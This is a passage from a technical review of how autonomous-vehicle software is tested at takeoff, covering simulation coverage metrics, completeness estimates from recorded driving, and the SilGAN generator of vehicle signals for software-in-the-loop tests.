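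Simulated pedestrians need varied behavior too, but more variety does not always make better tests. In *Assessing Behaviour Coverage in a Multi-Agent System Simulation for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*, Franco-Vivo (2025) placed six kinds of simulated pedestrian beside a straight road. Pedestrians that moved at random covered by far the largest number of different actions. With one pedestrian per test, however, only 3.8% of their tests produced an encounter in which the pedestrian stepped in front of the car while it could still avoid a collision, compared with 16% for pedestrians that had learned by trial and error. The random pedestrians' penalty for unnatural movement was also about seven times that of the most natural type. Franco-Vivo ended each test at the first avoidable encounter, so pedestrians that caused these encounters more often had less time to reach new situations, which lowered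 their measured coverage when only a few pedestrians were on the road.

### Counting only the runs that are evidence

A simulated run can fill a bin without providing evidence. For one scenario, Chandra Shekar and Arab list a collision, which they rate as low in severity, and a minimum distance of 30 metres between the car and the obstacle. If both results describe the same run, there was no collision.

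The problem grows when a neural network generates the traffic and the camera images as the test runs. Such a simulator, called a world model, can respond to what the ADS does, but it does not always produce what the tester requested. Someone who asks for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night may get a street in daylight with only cars on it. Cui, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *WM-Cov*, therefore keep separate accounts of what the tester requested, what happened and what is valid:

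realized coverage = requested conditions that occurred / requested conditions

valid coverage = requested conditions with a valid run / requested conditions

A run is valid if it is plausible, does not repeat an earlier failure and does not result from a simulator error. For example, an emergency stop where two pieces of the map fail to connect is not valid.

Cui and colleagues examined 1,219 dangerous-looking events from an existing traffic simulator. They classified 230 as real failures of the driving software, 299 as real events without a confirmed failure, and the other 690 (57%) as simulator errors. They then compared ways of choosing 100 of these events as evidence.

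| Rule for choosing 100 events | Coverage | Real failures | Errors or invalid events |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most coverage | 0.24 | 17 | 58 |
| Highest risk | 0.09 | 100 | 0 |
| WM-Cov | 0.23 | 99 | 0 |

Selecting for coverage alone would have filled more than half of the evidence with simulator errors. WM-Cov selected none, but this is less impressive than it looks because its rule deducts points for events that Cui and colleagues had already marked as likely errors. Their labels also need more work. When they checked 141 of them, they agreed on all the simulator errors but on only 41% of the labels overall, mainly because they could not settle which failures were duplicates.

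They then made 360 requests to a real world model, using two different driving programs. Of these, 304 (84%) produced a complete run and 56 a partial one. The rate of complete runs ranged from 58 out of 90 to 90 out of 90, depending on the driving program and the length of the run. Under one condition, the simulator produced files but the driving program never responded, so counting requests would have included tests in which nothing drove the car.

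Cui and colleagues also propose a rule for when to stop testing. Testing can end when recent runs add almost no valid coverage and no new kinds of failure, the estimated failure rate is precise enough, errors are rare and no required condition is missing. On a pool of constructed examples, testing stopped after 66 runs. The rule is the most useful part of the proposal because it also works with an ordinary simulator, but the developer has to choose the thresholds. Cui and colleagues say their results do not establish how much testing is enough for safety.

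### How a coverage figure misleads

A coverage figure can be correctly calculated and still give a false impression. An assessor can usually notice this without access to the software.

| What makes the figure too flattering | How to notice it |
| --- | --- |
| The tests reach every value but few combinations | A handful of tests would earn the same score |
| The ranges leave out the dangerous part | A known fatal crash fits into none of the bins |
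| The categories are too broad | The figure drops sharply when someone splits one of them |
| One example is enough to fill a category | Most tests fall into a few categories, and many others contain a single run |
| A model assigns the categories | People who watch the clips in a rare category do not find the situation in them |
| The simulator did not produce what the tester requested | The weather and positions in the log differ from the request |
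| Simulator errors count as dangerous events | The log shows collisions without contact, or emergency stops on an empty road |
| Simulated people move erratically | Coverage is high, but few tests force the car to react |
| The tests are too easy | A vehicle with its sensors switched off passes too |
| The results come from older software | Repeating some of the tests on the current version changes the outcome |

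### Sifakis's objection

Joseph Sifakis, one of the researchers behind the 2024 standard and winner of the 2007 Turing Award in computer science, gave an interview to 肖 (2026) in October 2026. Its title, *对话图灵奖得主希发基思：百亿英里仿真里程证明不了Robotaxi安全*, includes the claim that ten billion simulated miles cannot prove a robotaxi safe. Sifakis argued that engineers who test conventional software have a mature theory of which cases the tests must cover. He said that nobody has built such a theory for automated vehicles, and that without one there is no scientific basis for calling a robotaxi safe.

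Sifakis was equally dismissive of American companies that advertise 10 or 11 billion simulated miles without an accident. He considered the number meaningless unless the company relates it to real driving and states the weather, the roads and the configuration of the vehicle. He is right, because if nobody ever stands in front of the car in the simulation, ten billion miles provide no evidence about how it moves off with a pedestrian at the bumper.

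Sifakis counts about 15 different driving maneuvers. A developer can verify each one separately but must then verify their combinations, which is harder. Fifteen maneuvers make 225 sequences of two and 3,375 of three. In another interview that month, *图灵奖得主希发基思：警惕AI“要挟式”示强，AI闯祸必须对开发者追责* (吴, 2026), Sifakis stressed that maneuvers that are reliable on their own may not be reliable in sequence. For example, when a takeoff leads straight into a turn, the person in danger may be a cyclist beside the vehicle instead of a pedestrian in front of it.

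Sifakis has advised the Chinese ride-hailing company Cao Cao Mobility since June 2026. The company plans to run 100,000 robotaxis by 2030 and is building its safety case around picking up and dropping off passengers, an approach he praises. But *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of testing at several companies, found no established method for deciding when coverage is sufficient. *From Research to Practice* (2026) included only one study on the completeness of testing for systems that use a single network. Practitioners considered that study highly relevant but still struggled to set coverage targets and judge how much coverage was achievable.

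The objection is strongest before a release, when a developer has mostly test results to go on. It goes too far for a fleet already in service, because Waymo's injury rates are evidence of safety in the cities it serves, even without a theory of coverage. Sifakis's comparison with conventional software also overstates what coverage can show. Tests can run every branch of a program and still miss a bug, and Li and colleagues themselves write that testing can only detect violations. Software engineers' advantage over developers of automated vehicles is largely that they agree on when to stop testing.

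Developers can use coverage measures to check whether a simulator rarely produces a certain kind of traffic or whether a list of tests contains no stopped vehicles, and to compare two test sets that use the same categories. The measures cannot give the probability that the next takeoff will injure someone, because they do not weight situations by how often they occur and they leave out situations that nobody listed.

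A useful coverage report would therefore list the tested parameters and their values alongside the percentage covered. For the 16 takeoff tests, it would give the values of all six parameters, the shares of pairs, triples and full combinations reached, the number of valid runs and the software version. An assessor could then see, for example, that the distances end at 3.7 metres and ask why.

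## Estimating what recorded driving has missed

A developer can estimate from its recordings how common unlisted situations still are, though it cannot count them. These calculations also help it decide whether to record more.

### How many recordings it takes to see every type

Someone who collects football stickers gets mostly duplicates towards the end. If an album has N equally common stickers, the average number a collector has to buy to fill it is

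N × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/N)

Collecting a full set of 100 equally common stickers takes about 520 random draws on average, about 100 of them to find the last one. Types of takeoff are not equally common, and the rarest one largely determines the total. As in the calculation for failure-free miles, a 95% chance of seeing a type with frequency p at least once requires about 3/p takeoffs. For a type that occurs once in 100,000 takeoffs, that means about 300,000 takeoffs.

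In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) used the sticker problem to decide when to stop recording. They sort recorded driving into types and note how often each occurs. They then add one imaginary type, with a frequency they choose, and scale the others down. A computer draws types at random with these frequencies until it has drawn every type, and repeats this many times. The result is the number of recordings that would include every type, even the imaginary one, in 95% of attempts. A developer that has more recordings than this and has found no new type can stop.

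The table gives this number for two lists that Hauer and colleagues made up and for real motorway recordings that Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*.

| List | Known types | Missing type is 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented, motorway | 45 | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
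| Invented, city | 30 | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |
| Real, motorway | 64 | 3,853 | 29,544 | 296,881 |
| Real, motorway | 128 | 29,986 | 35,549 | 301,999 |
| Real, motorway | 253 | 35,773 | 39,144 | 296,292 |

Most entries are close to 3/p for the imaginary type. Where they are much higher, the list already contains a known type that is rarer still. (The 333,595 is 11% above what the formula gives. Hauer and colleagues do not explain this, and it may be an error in their simulation.)

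A fleet that drives 4 million miles a week, at two takeoffs per mile, would collect 300,000 takeoffs in about six hours. Its data would still be incomplete, because the calculation assumes that the recordings are independent, and takeoffs on the same afternoon share the weather, the light and often the junction. A taxi in a traffic jam may move off twenty times behind the same lorry. If every twenty takeoffs provide only as much information as one independent takeoff, 300,000 of them count as 15,000 and rule out only types more common than about 1 in 5,000. Hauer and colleagues also warn that continued recording in the flatlands is unlikely to show what happens in the mountains.

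The calculation also allows for only one missing type. For their invented motorway list, Hauer and colleagues conclude that, with 99% probability, no type as common as 1 in 10,000 is missing. This is too strong, because the calculation shows only that a given type that common would have turned up with 99% probability. Suppose 50 types of takeoff each occur once in 100,000 takeoffs. After 300,000 takeoffs, a developer would on average still be missing two or three of them, and the chance of having seen all 50 would be only 8%. Raising that chance to 95% would take nearly 700,000 takeoffs.

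### Counting the types seen only once

The Good-Turing estimate needs no imaginary type. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. If n recordings contain f₁ types that appear exactly once, then

chance that the next recording is of an unseen type ≈ f₁ / n

If we remove one recording at random, the chance that the rest contain no other of its type is exactly f₁/n, because f₁ of the n recordings are the only ones of their type. The next recording has about the same chance of being a new type.

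If 40 types of takeoff appear exactly once in 10,000 recorded takeoffs, the chance that the next takeoff is of an unseen type is about 0.4%, or one in 250. A taxi that moves off a few hundred times a day would meet an unseen type about once a day.

The estimate does not give the number of unseen types. There could be 40 that each occur once in 10,000 takeoffs, or 400 that each occur once in 100,000. Another 100,000 takeoffs would include practically all of the 40, but only about 63% of the 400.

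The estimate also does not measure how dangerous the unseen types are. A developer could get 0.4% whether its taxis' rare takeoffs happen behind a street sweeper or with a child at the bumper. One way to address this is to apply the formula only to takeoffs in which somebody came close to the vehicle. If 200 of the 10,000 takeoffs met this condition and 6 types appeared once among them, the next such takeoff would have a 3% chance of being a new type.

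Like a coverage figure, the estimate depends on how finely the developer sorts its recordings. If it sorts takeoffs by the color of the car ahead, many types will appear only once, which raises the estimate. If it uses only the types "somebody in front" and "nobody in front", neither will appear just once, and the estimate will be zero. Even with sensible types, an estimate of zero is too optimistic, since 10,000 takeoffs can easily miss a type that occurs on average once in 5,000.

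### Completeness measures on real recordings

A developer can also plot the number of different types found against the number of recordings. The curve flattens as new types become rare, and its slope at any point is roughly the Good-Turing estimate. In *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment*, De Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), of the Dutch research institute TNO, discuss a similar measure that counts the different sequences of maneuvers other road users perform. They object that the count cannot be expressed as a percentage because nobody knows the total number of sequences.

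They therefore measured how much of the recorded driving their list of scenarios covers. Their data, called highD, are drone recordings of more than 40,000 km of driving by cars and lorries on six stretches of German motorway. Treating each of about 110,000 vehicles in turn as the automated one, they found more than 200,000 scenarios in ten categories. About 75% of all moments belonged to at least one scenario. In the other 25%, either no other vehicle was nearby or no nearby vehicle was doing anything on the list.

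The figure would rise to 100% if De Gelder and colleagues added the category "no vehicle ahead". The new category would complete the description of the data without adding any driving, so the measure cannot show what the drones never filmed. The researchers leave the completeness of the recordings to future research.

Their measures are more useful for searching logs. One gives the share of road users inside a box around the vehicle who belong to at least one scenario. For takeoffs, the box could cover the first 4 metres ahead of the bumper when the brake releases. Engineers could then watch every recording in which a road user inside the box belonged to no scenario.

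Roßberg and colleagues applied the sticker calculation to the same motorway data. They cut the data into three-second clips and trained a neural network on 9,841 of them to sort them into a fixed number of categories. With 64 categories, the clips were enough to rule out a missing type of 1 in 1,000, but with 128 categories they would have needed 29,986 clips. That is almost exactly the number needed to see a type that makes up one clip in 9,841, so presumably at least one category contained only one clip. They think this contradicts Hauer's finding that the number of types hardly matters, but the invented city list shows the same effect because it also contains very rare types.

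Neither result shows that the motorway data are complete. Roßberg and colleagues selected the clips so that left lane changes, right lane changes and driving straight on were about equally common, which they are not on a motorway. A type that makes up 1 in 1,000 clips may therefore be much rarer on the road. The network also puts every clip into the nearest existing category, so it can never identify a new one. If a developer sorted takeoffs this way, a takeoff with somebody crouching at the bumper would probably end up among the ordinary ones.

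### Takeoffs in public data

*Towards learning-based planning* (Karnchanachari, Geromichalos and colleagues, 2024) describes nuPlan, one of the largest public datasets of city driving with scenario labels. The dataset contains 1,282 hours of driving, all by human drivers, in Las Vegas, Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, with 73 types of scenario. The researchers left out driving at night and in heavy rain because it would have made their automatic labels worse.

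Karnchanachari and colleagues give no total for takeoffs. They define in detail the 14 of the 73 types used to grade a planning competition, and none of the 14 is a takeoff. Several have names like "starting left turn", but their definitions exclude stopped cars, so they describe a moving car entering an intersection. The definition of "waiting for pedestrian to cross" also excludes stopped cars.

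A user can find takeoffs by looking for moments when the recorded speed rises from zero. At an assumed 20 takeoffs an hour, the 1,282 hours of driving would contain about 25,600. There is about a 23% chance that these include at least one case of a type that occurs once in 100,000 takeoffs. Camera and lidar data are public for only 128 of the hours, so engineers who found such a case would probably be unable to see what the sensors recorded.

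The labels are also unsuitable for estimating how often something happens. Karnchanachari and colleagues checked 100 examples of each type by hand to make sure that labelled scenarios were correct, but put less weight on the scenarios the labels missed. Counts from the labels are therefore likely to be too low. The researchers inferred green lights from the movement of traffic, then moved the start of each green phase back by a fixed time because drivers take a moment to set off. The inferred color was right in 68.7% of about 1,000 frames that they labelled by hand. A developer cannot use the inferred colors to measure how soon a car moves off after a light change, or to tell who was still on the crossing.

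The number of labelled scenarios can make a dataset seem larger than it is. *From Prediction to Planning With Goal Conditioned Lane Graph Traversals* (Hallgarten, Stoll and Zell, 2023) reports more than 30 million scenarios in just over 1,300 hours of nuPlan training data, or about six per second. These overlap heavily, so they should not be counted as independent recordings in the sticker calculation. The researchers took at most 4,000 scenarios for each of 70 types and got about 150,000 instead of the possible 280,000, so at least 33 types must have had fewer than 4,000.

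Filtering can remove takeoffs from a dataset before anyone counts them. *ScenarioNet* (2023), a platform that converts public driving data for use in a simulator, keeps only Waymo clips in which the car moves more than 10 metres, to exclude long waits at red lights. A car that accelerates at 1 metre per second squared needs about 4.5 seconds to cover 10 metres. The filter also deletes clips in which the car waits, creeps forward and stops again for a pedestrian before covering that distance.

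### Estimating how often a dangerous takeoff occurs

Exposure is easier to estimate than completeness because it concerns a type of situation that the developer already knows. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) reviews ways to reduce the test driving needed before release. One approach it describes expresses exposure as the expected number of occurrences per hour of driving. If a pedestrian steps out in one of every 100,000 takeoffs, a vehicle that takes off 20 times an hour will encounter this once every 5,000 hours on average.

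Such estimates usually depend on a few cases, so the developer should use an upper limit as well as the average. The best estimate is 1 in 100,000 in all four rows of the table.

| Takeoffs recorded | Cases found | Upper limit at 95% confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 in 21,000 |
| 400,000 | 4 | 1 in 44,000 |
| 1 million | 10 | 1 in 59,000 |
| 4 million | 40 | 1 in 77,000 |

When a situation appears only once in recorded driving, its true frequency could be nearly five times the estimate. If the developer then multiplies exposure by a failure rate from staged tests, the result carries the uncertainty of both. Betschinske and colleagues explain that two estimates with 97.5% confidence each give a combined confidence of at least 95%.

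Exposure also depends on the vehicle. Betschinske and colleagues cite earlier work showing that an automated system influences which situations it gets into. An ADS that waits two seconds after the light changes will meet fewer late pedestrians than the human drivers in nuPlan did, and one that sets off faster will meet more. Traffic also changes, so old recordings become less reliable.

Researchers can use near misses to estimate the frequency of collisions that nobody has recorded. Extreme value analysis fits a curve to the closest encounters, for example the smallest gap to a pedestrian in each takeoff, and extends it to a gap of zero. In the studies that Betschinske and colleagues reviewed, this took far less driving than waiting for collisions, and the estimates agreed with accident statistics. But the estimates depended heavily on how the researchers measured closeness. In takeoffs,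 the method also misses people the sensors did not detect, because the log contains no gap to measure.

More of the same data would not solve that problem either. Betschinske and colleagues warn that a developer that collects data in the wrong way may never reach full coverage, however much it records, and that full coverage may be impossible in principle. The Good-Turing estimate applies to the next takeoff on the same routes, with the same sensors and at the same times of day. A fleet that never operates near schools can therefore bring its estimate close to zero without having recorded a school crossing patrol.

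### When to search, record or generate

A developer should search the existing logs first because that takes the fewest resources. A more thorough search is worthwhile when people near the bumper fit no category, when the labels were designed to avoid false alarms, or when someone has filtered out short movements.

Recording more makes sense as long as new types of takeoff keep turning up. The developer can expect one new type about every n/f₁ takeoffs, and should calculate this separately for each part of the ODD. If an estimated 0.01% of takeoffs by day and 2% on rainy nights are of unseen types, another thousand takeoffs in each condition would include about 20 of unseen types on rainy nights and probably none by day. Betschinske and colleagues also describe choosing routes where relevant events are frequent. These events are more frequent there than in the ODD as a whole, so the developer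 needs ordinary driving to estimate exposure. Generating maneuvers can't replace recording, because engineers rarely request a type of takeoff that nobody has met or imagined.

Generating examples is the right choice when the developer knows the type of situation but cannot record enough examples in time. Suppose it wants 20 recordings of a pedestrian stepping out, which happens once in 100,000 takeoffs. With 100 test vehicles that each move off 300 times a day, collecting them takes about 67 days, or about 18 years if it happens once in 10 million takeoffs. *From Real-World Traffic Data* (2025) combines searching and generating for motorways by extracting safety-relevant scenarios from recordings and then sampling critical variations of them.

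A developer may need to generate tests even for a type of situation it has recorded often. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt argue that replaying recorded drives is generally no better than testing at random, and that each new system needs new test cases. Suppose a recorded pedestrian steps out one second after the light changes. This is a hard test for software that sets off at once. Software that waits two seconds is still stationary when the pedestrian steps out, so a hard test for it needs a pedestrian who steps out later.

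A situation can be severe enough to justify testing regardless of these estimates. After Cruise's second takeoff, a developer had reason to generate hundreds of variations of a person ending up under a car without first estimating how often that happens.

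## Generating the vehicle's own signals during takeoff

To generate a takeoff, a developer needs the signals inside the vehicle as well as the movements of the people around it. The programs that control the engine, gearbox and brakes work from signals such as vehicle speed, engine speed and selected gear, not from images of the street. In software-in-the-loop testing, engineers have to supply these signals themselves.

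### Signals that have to fit one another

A takeoff triggers many functions within a few seconds. In a bus or lorry, the engine may start automatically, the parking brake releases, the gearbox shifts up and the cabin heating starts to circulate air. Parthasarathy and Johansson (2021), who developed *SilGAN* at Volvo and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, give this as a reason to test takeoffs in many variations.

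Testing several functions together requires signals that are consistent with one another. Suppose a bus has wheels 3 metres in circumference, and its engine turns 12 times per wheel turn in second gear and 8.4 times in third. At 20 km/h, the engine runs at about 1,330 revolutions per minute in second gear and 930 in third. If the test signals show a shift from second to third without this drop in engine speed, the software may register a fault and run its emergency routine instead of the code the engineer wanted to test.

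This relation does not hold in the first seconds of a takeoff. If the engine turns 21 times per turn of the wheels in first gear and idles at 600 revolutions per minute, idling corresponds to a vehicle speed of about 5 km/h. Below that speed, the clutch or torque converter has to slip, by an amount that depends on the load, the slope and how far the driver presses the accelerator.

Engineers usually produce such signals with a plant model, a set of equations that describes the vehicle. *PATH* (2024), a dataset for research on detecting anomalies, comes from a plant model of an electric vehicle. In this model, a simulated driver compares the actual speed with a target and operates the pedals, and a controller converts the pedal positions into motor torque and braking. The signals are consistent because the program calculates them from one another. But someone has to write the equations, which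 Parthasarathy and Johansson say takes a lot of work when a test covers several control programs and minutes of driving.

Replaying recordings avoids the equations, but engineers must find the right recordings and are largely limited to what the vehicles happened to do.

### An earlier attempt with two signals

Parthasarathy, Bäckström and colleagues (2020), in *Controlled time series generation for automotive software-in-the-loop testing using GANs*, tried to generate signals that are as controllable as hand-drawn ones and as realistic as recordings. They trained a neural network on 100,000 recordings of vehicle speed and engine speed from 19 Volvo buses. Its encoder compresses a recording into five or ten numbers, called a latent code, and its generator turns a code back into signals. Similar codes usually give similar signals.

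To test how software handles a bus coming to a halt, the researchers drew a rough stop by hand and picked a real one from the recordings. They then generated signals from codes on the straight line between the codes of these two stops, producing a series that gradually became more like the real one. Equal steps between codes do not produce equal changes in the signals, so a search program chose points along the line so that similarity to the recording rose smoothly.

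They measured similarity with an index that runs from 0 to 1 and was developed for comparing images. After looking at 15 reconstructed signals, they judged a value above 0.9 to be good. The index needs a reference for comparison, so someone has to find and label suitable recordings.

### From one sketch to three signals

SilGAN needs a sketch of only one signal, which Parthasarathy and Johansson call a template. For a takeoff, the template could be a line that stays at zero for 256 seconds, rises steeply and then levels off. SilGAN adds the detail and generates the other two signals.

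The training data come from the same 19 buses, recorded over three to five years. They consist of about 200,000 snapshots of vehicle speed, engine speed and selected gear, each 512 seconds long with one value per second. A program makes templates from the recordings by smoothing each signal, finding its main turning points and joining them with straight lines. Each template is therefore paired with the real maneuver it was made from.

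To generate a maneuver, an encoder E first turns the template into a latent code. The program then draws a second code, c₂, at random from a normal distribution. This code determines what the sketch leaves open, such as the moment when the gearbox shifts. A generator G combines the two:

maneuver = G(E(template), c₂)

With a new c₂, the same template gives a different takeoff. During training, a further network, the discriminator D, learns to give recorded maneuvers a score of 1 and generated ones a score of 0. Its loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is

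(D(recorded) − 1)² + D(generated)²

while the generator's loss is (D(generated) − 1)². A generated takeoff that scores 0.3 gives the generator a loss of 0.49, and the loss shrinks as the signals become harder to tell from a recording. Parthasarathy and Johansson add other terms to this adversarial loss.

| Loss | What it compares | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adversarial | The discriminator's score with the score of a real recording | Makes the three signals realistic together |
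| Pairing | The sketched signal in the generated maneuver with the same signal in the recording behind the template | Keeps the maneuver close to the sketch |
| Cycle | The template with one that a reverse network recovers from the generated maneuver | Preserves the information in the sketch |
| Identity | A template or maneuver with its own reconstruction | Makes training easier |
| Code reconstruction | The codes that went in with those recovered from the output | Keeps the codes close to a normal distribution, so that random draws work |

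They added the pairing loss because, without it, how well the maneuvers followed the template depended on the random starting values of the training.

Another stage extends the maneuver to 1,024 seconds. It takes a 256-second maneuver and generates 768 seconds before it and 768 seconds after it. The program then cuts a random 1,024-second piece that always contains the original maneuver, and a separate discriminator scores that piece. The added length is useful for takeoffs because software can behave differently after a long wait than after a brief stop. Training took about 15 passes through the data and less than four hours on a single graphics processor.

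### How well the checks support the signals

Parthasarathy and Johansson turned about 20,000 unused templates into maneuvers, then used the reverse network to recover the templates. The recovered templates had an average similarity of about 0.95 to the originals, on the same index as in 2020. This shows that the generated maneuver still contains the information in the template. It is weak evidence about the other two signals, because the reverse network could recover a perfect speed template even from a maneuver with an implausible engine speed.

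For the other signals, they looked at about a hundred randomly chosen maneuvers and judged that vehicle speed, engine speed and gear changes fitted together plausibly. Even if all hundred were fine, up to 3% of the maneuvers could still be implausible, by the same rule of three divided by the number of tests, or up to 300 in 10,000 generated takeoffs. It would be more informative to calculate the ratio of engine speed to vehicle speed in every maneuver and compare it with the ratio for the selected gear.

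### Mixing three kinds of takeoff

A single template describes a narrow range of takeoffs, so Parthasarathy and Johansson combine three:

- the bus stands still for all 512 seconds
- the bus stands still for half that time and then moves off
- the bus drives, stops once and then takes off

The encoder turns each template into a code, and the three codes form the corners of a triangle. To pick a point in the triangle, the program draws three random weights that add up to 1, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3. It multiplies each code by its weight and adds up the results. All mixtures are equally likely. The generator then turns the mixed code and a random c₂ into a maneuver.

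Parthasarathy and Johansson overstate the case when they write that this guarantees maneuvers within the conditions set by the three templates. In generative models, points between two codes often give sensible intermediate results, but here the generator receives only single-template codes during training, and the discriminator never scores a mixture. A code halfway between standing still and moving off might give a slow or late takeoff, or it might give a bus that creeps along for minutes at a speed no driver would choose. An engineer therefore has to check the results.

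### Steering a takeoff into a branch of the code

Parthasarathy and Johansson then used the triangle to look for a takeoff that triggers one particular branch of a program. Their example is a small function, *agg_to*, meant to recognize aggressive takeoffs. It calculates three averages from signals scaled to run from 0 to 1:

- m₁, the vehicle speed from second 256 to second 350
- m₂, the vehicle speed from second 350 to second 512
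- m₃, the engine speed during the first 256 seconds

The function returns 1 if m₁ lies between 0.49 and 0.51, m₂ lies between 0.59 and 0.61, and m₃ is below 0.08. Otherwise it returns 0.

None of about 100,000 random mixtures produced a 1. By the rule of three, fewer than about one in 33,000 maneuvers from this triangle meets the condition. Random sampling also gets no feedback, because the function returns 0 whether a takeoff misses the condition narrowly or widely.

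The solution is to make the program report how far away it is. A tool replaces every comparison with a subtraction, so that "a < b" becomes a − b, which is negative when the condition holds. "And" becomes the larger of two values, "or" the smaller, and "not" a change of sign. For *agg_to* this gives

S = max(0.49 − m₁, m₁ − 0.51, 0.59 − m₂, m₂ − 0.61, m₃ − 0.08)

and the function returns 1 exactly when S is negative. Three invented takeoffs show the difference.

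| Takeoff | m₁ | m₂ | m₃ | *agg_to* returns | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.19 |
| B | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 1 | −0.01 |

The original function cannot distinguish A from B, but S shows that B is much closer and that B's biggest error is driving too fast after second 350. Every step from the codes to S is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in the weights or in c₂ would change S, and then adjust them in the direction that lowers S fastest. This method, gradient descent, is also used to train neural networks.

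Gradient descent alone often gets stuck, because S hardly changes over large parts of the triangle. The search therefore draws random samples first and starts gradient descent from the one with the lowest S. In most cases, 10 to 50 samples followed by a few tens of gradient steps were enough to trigger the branch.

That is a big improvement on 100,000 failures, but the comparison overstates the method's advantage. A tester could trigger *agg_to* by hand in a minute, with an engine speed of 0 for 256 seconds and a vehicle speed of 0.5 and then 0.6. SilGAN is useful because it reaches the branch with a realistic maneuver, so its value depends on how realistic that maneuver is. The search keeps the weights inside the triangle, but c₂ can leave the range used to train the generator. It probably doesn't move far in only a few tens of steps, but the maneuvers found by the search are the ones that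 most need checking.

The function also detects aggressive driving poorly. If a value of 1 stands for 100 km/h, a bus that accelerates gently at 0.5 metres per second squared to 61 km/h has the same average speed over the 94 seconds as one that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared to 52 km/h. Both can satisfy the condition, but only the second would throw a standing passenger off balance. A search for branch coverage takes the code as given, so it does not reveal that the condition is wrong.

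Real control software would be harder to search. The method can handle several independent branches, including nested ones, with one search for each. It can't handle "equals" conditions directly, so an engineer would have to rewrite "gear equals 1" as "gear lies between 0.5 and 1.5". It also doesn't cover programs with non-differentiable steps before the branch, which Parthasarathy and Johansson leave for future work. Such steps are probably common in control software, for example a counter that waits until the brake pedal has been down for three cycles.

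### What SilGAN cannot reproduce

SilGAN produces one value per second, which is too coarse for the start of a takeoff. A vehicle can reach someone close to its bumper in little more than a second, during which SilGAN produces only one or two values. The Cruise car stopped for a twentieth of a second before it dragged the woman, so a recording with one value per second would have had only a 5% chance of showing the stop.

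A signal with one value per second also loses fast vibrations. *Drivetrain simulation using variational autoencoders* (Sharma, Urrea-Quintero and colleagues, 2025) explains that a sudden change in torque twists the driveshaft and sets off vibrations at 0 to 2 and 8 to 12 cycles per second. One value per second can only represent oscillations with cycles longer than two seconds. A vibration of exactly 10 cycles per second would be at the same point in its cycle at every reading, so it would look like a constant.

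Manufacturers often have only sparse signals, because hardware, cost and privacy limit what they can record from customers' vehicles. *Bridging the Resolution Gap* (Jatupattrapiboorn and Farooq, 2025), a master's thesis at Chalmers with an adviser from Volvo, presents a generative model meant to produce detailed signals from sparse ones. Such a model can add the detail that usually occurs between two readings, but it cannot show whether the brake grabbed in a particular takeoff.

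The three signals also leave out the parking brake, the automatic engine start and the cabin heating, which are the functions that made takeoff interesting. The pedals, brake pressure, load and slope are missing too. An electric robotaxi has no idling engine and usually only one gear, so its developer would need a different set of signals and a new training run.

SilGAN produces the whole maneuver before the test starts, so the software cannot influence it. This suits programs that only observe, like *agg_to*. But if a gearbox controller decides to stay in second gear while the generated signals show a shift to third, the signals it receives from then on no longer result from its own decisions. Testing such a controller requires a simulation that responds to its output, like the plant model in *PATH*.

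The discriminator penalizes anything that does not look like the recordings, so training steers the generator away from faults such as a jammed parking brake or a wheel-speed sensor that drops out, unless the buses recorded many such cases. An engineer can add a fault afterwards by overwriting one of the signals, but then has to work out how the fault would have changed the others.

The biggest gap is that Parthasarathy and Johansson do not report finding any real bugs. They show that SilGAN can reach a branch in a small example, but not that it finds more errors than the alternatives. To compare them, researchers could plant known errors in real control software, test it for the same number of hours with recorded takeoffs, with a plant model and with SilGAN, and count the errors found with each.

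### Newer generators

Several newer generators of vehicle signals are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until a plausible signal remains. Sokolov, Behnia and Karbowski (2026), in *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models for Vehicle Speed Trajectory Generation*, generate a car's speed from one stop to the next, so each trip begins with a takeoff. Ramesh, Snoeck and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Models for Energy-Efficient Driving*, generate the battery current for a given speed and outside temperature. Sharma and colleagues generate jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, using an encoder and a decoder without diffusion.

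| Work | Recordings | Values | Intended use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sokolov and colleagues | 6,367 trips from a 2007 survey in the Chicago region | 1 per second | Mainly energy assessment |
| Ramesh and colleagues | 11,945 trips by nine commercial electric vehicles | 512 per trip | Planning for delivery fleets |
| Sharma and colleagues | 1,098 windows of 1.2 seconds from a test bench | 50 per second | Ride comfort |

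Sokolov and colleagues found that many generators produce trips that do not begin and end at rest. This happened in 12% of trips from one adversarial network and 23% from two models that generate each value from the previous ones. Building strict physical rules into the training of a diffusion model made the problem worse, and every trip violated the condition. The researchers got good results with mild penalties that apply only above a threshold, such as an acceleration of 4 metres per second squared. A classifier trained to tell their best model's trips from real ones did no better than chance.

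The model still handles takeoffs poorly. If a generated trip starts at more than 0.5 metres per second, the program forces the starting speed to zero with a linear ramp over three seconds, so the ramp partly determines the takeoff. The program also smooths every trip. The shortest recorded trip covers 257 metres, so the model was not trained on a car pulling away and stopping for someone after 2 metres. The penalties also discourage braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, although Sokolov and colleagues put the limit for a passenger car at 8 to 10. The model can also imitate a heavy truck, but the survey contained no heavy commercial vehicles, so its truck takeoffs come from altered car data.

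The model by Ramesh and colleagues does something close to SilGAN's main task, adding a signal that fits a given one. Leaving out speed raised the error sharply, while leaving out temperature had little effect. It also helped to process speed and temperature with a separate encoder first, as SilGAN does with its template. Without the encoder, the overall distribution of current values was about nine times further from the real one. But they stretch or compress every trip to 512 values. In a half-hour trip, each value covers 3.5 seconds, so a brisk takeoff to 20 km/h takes up one or two values.

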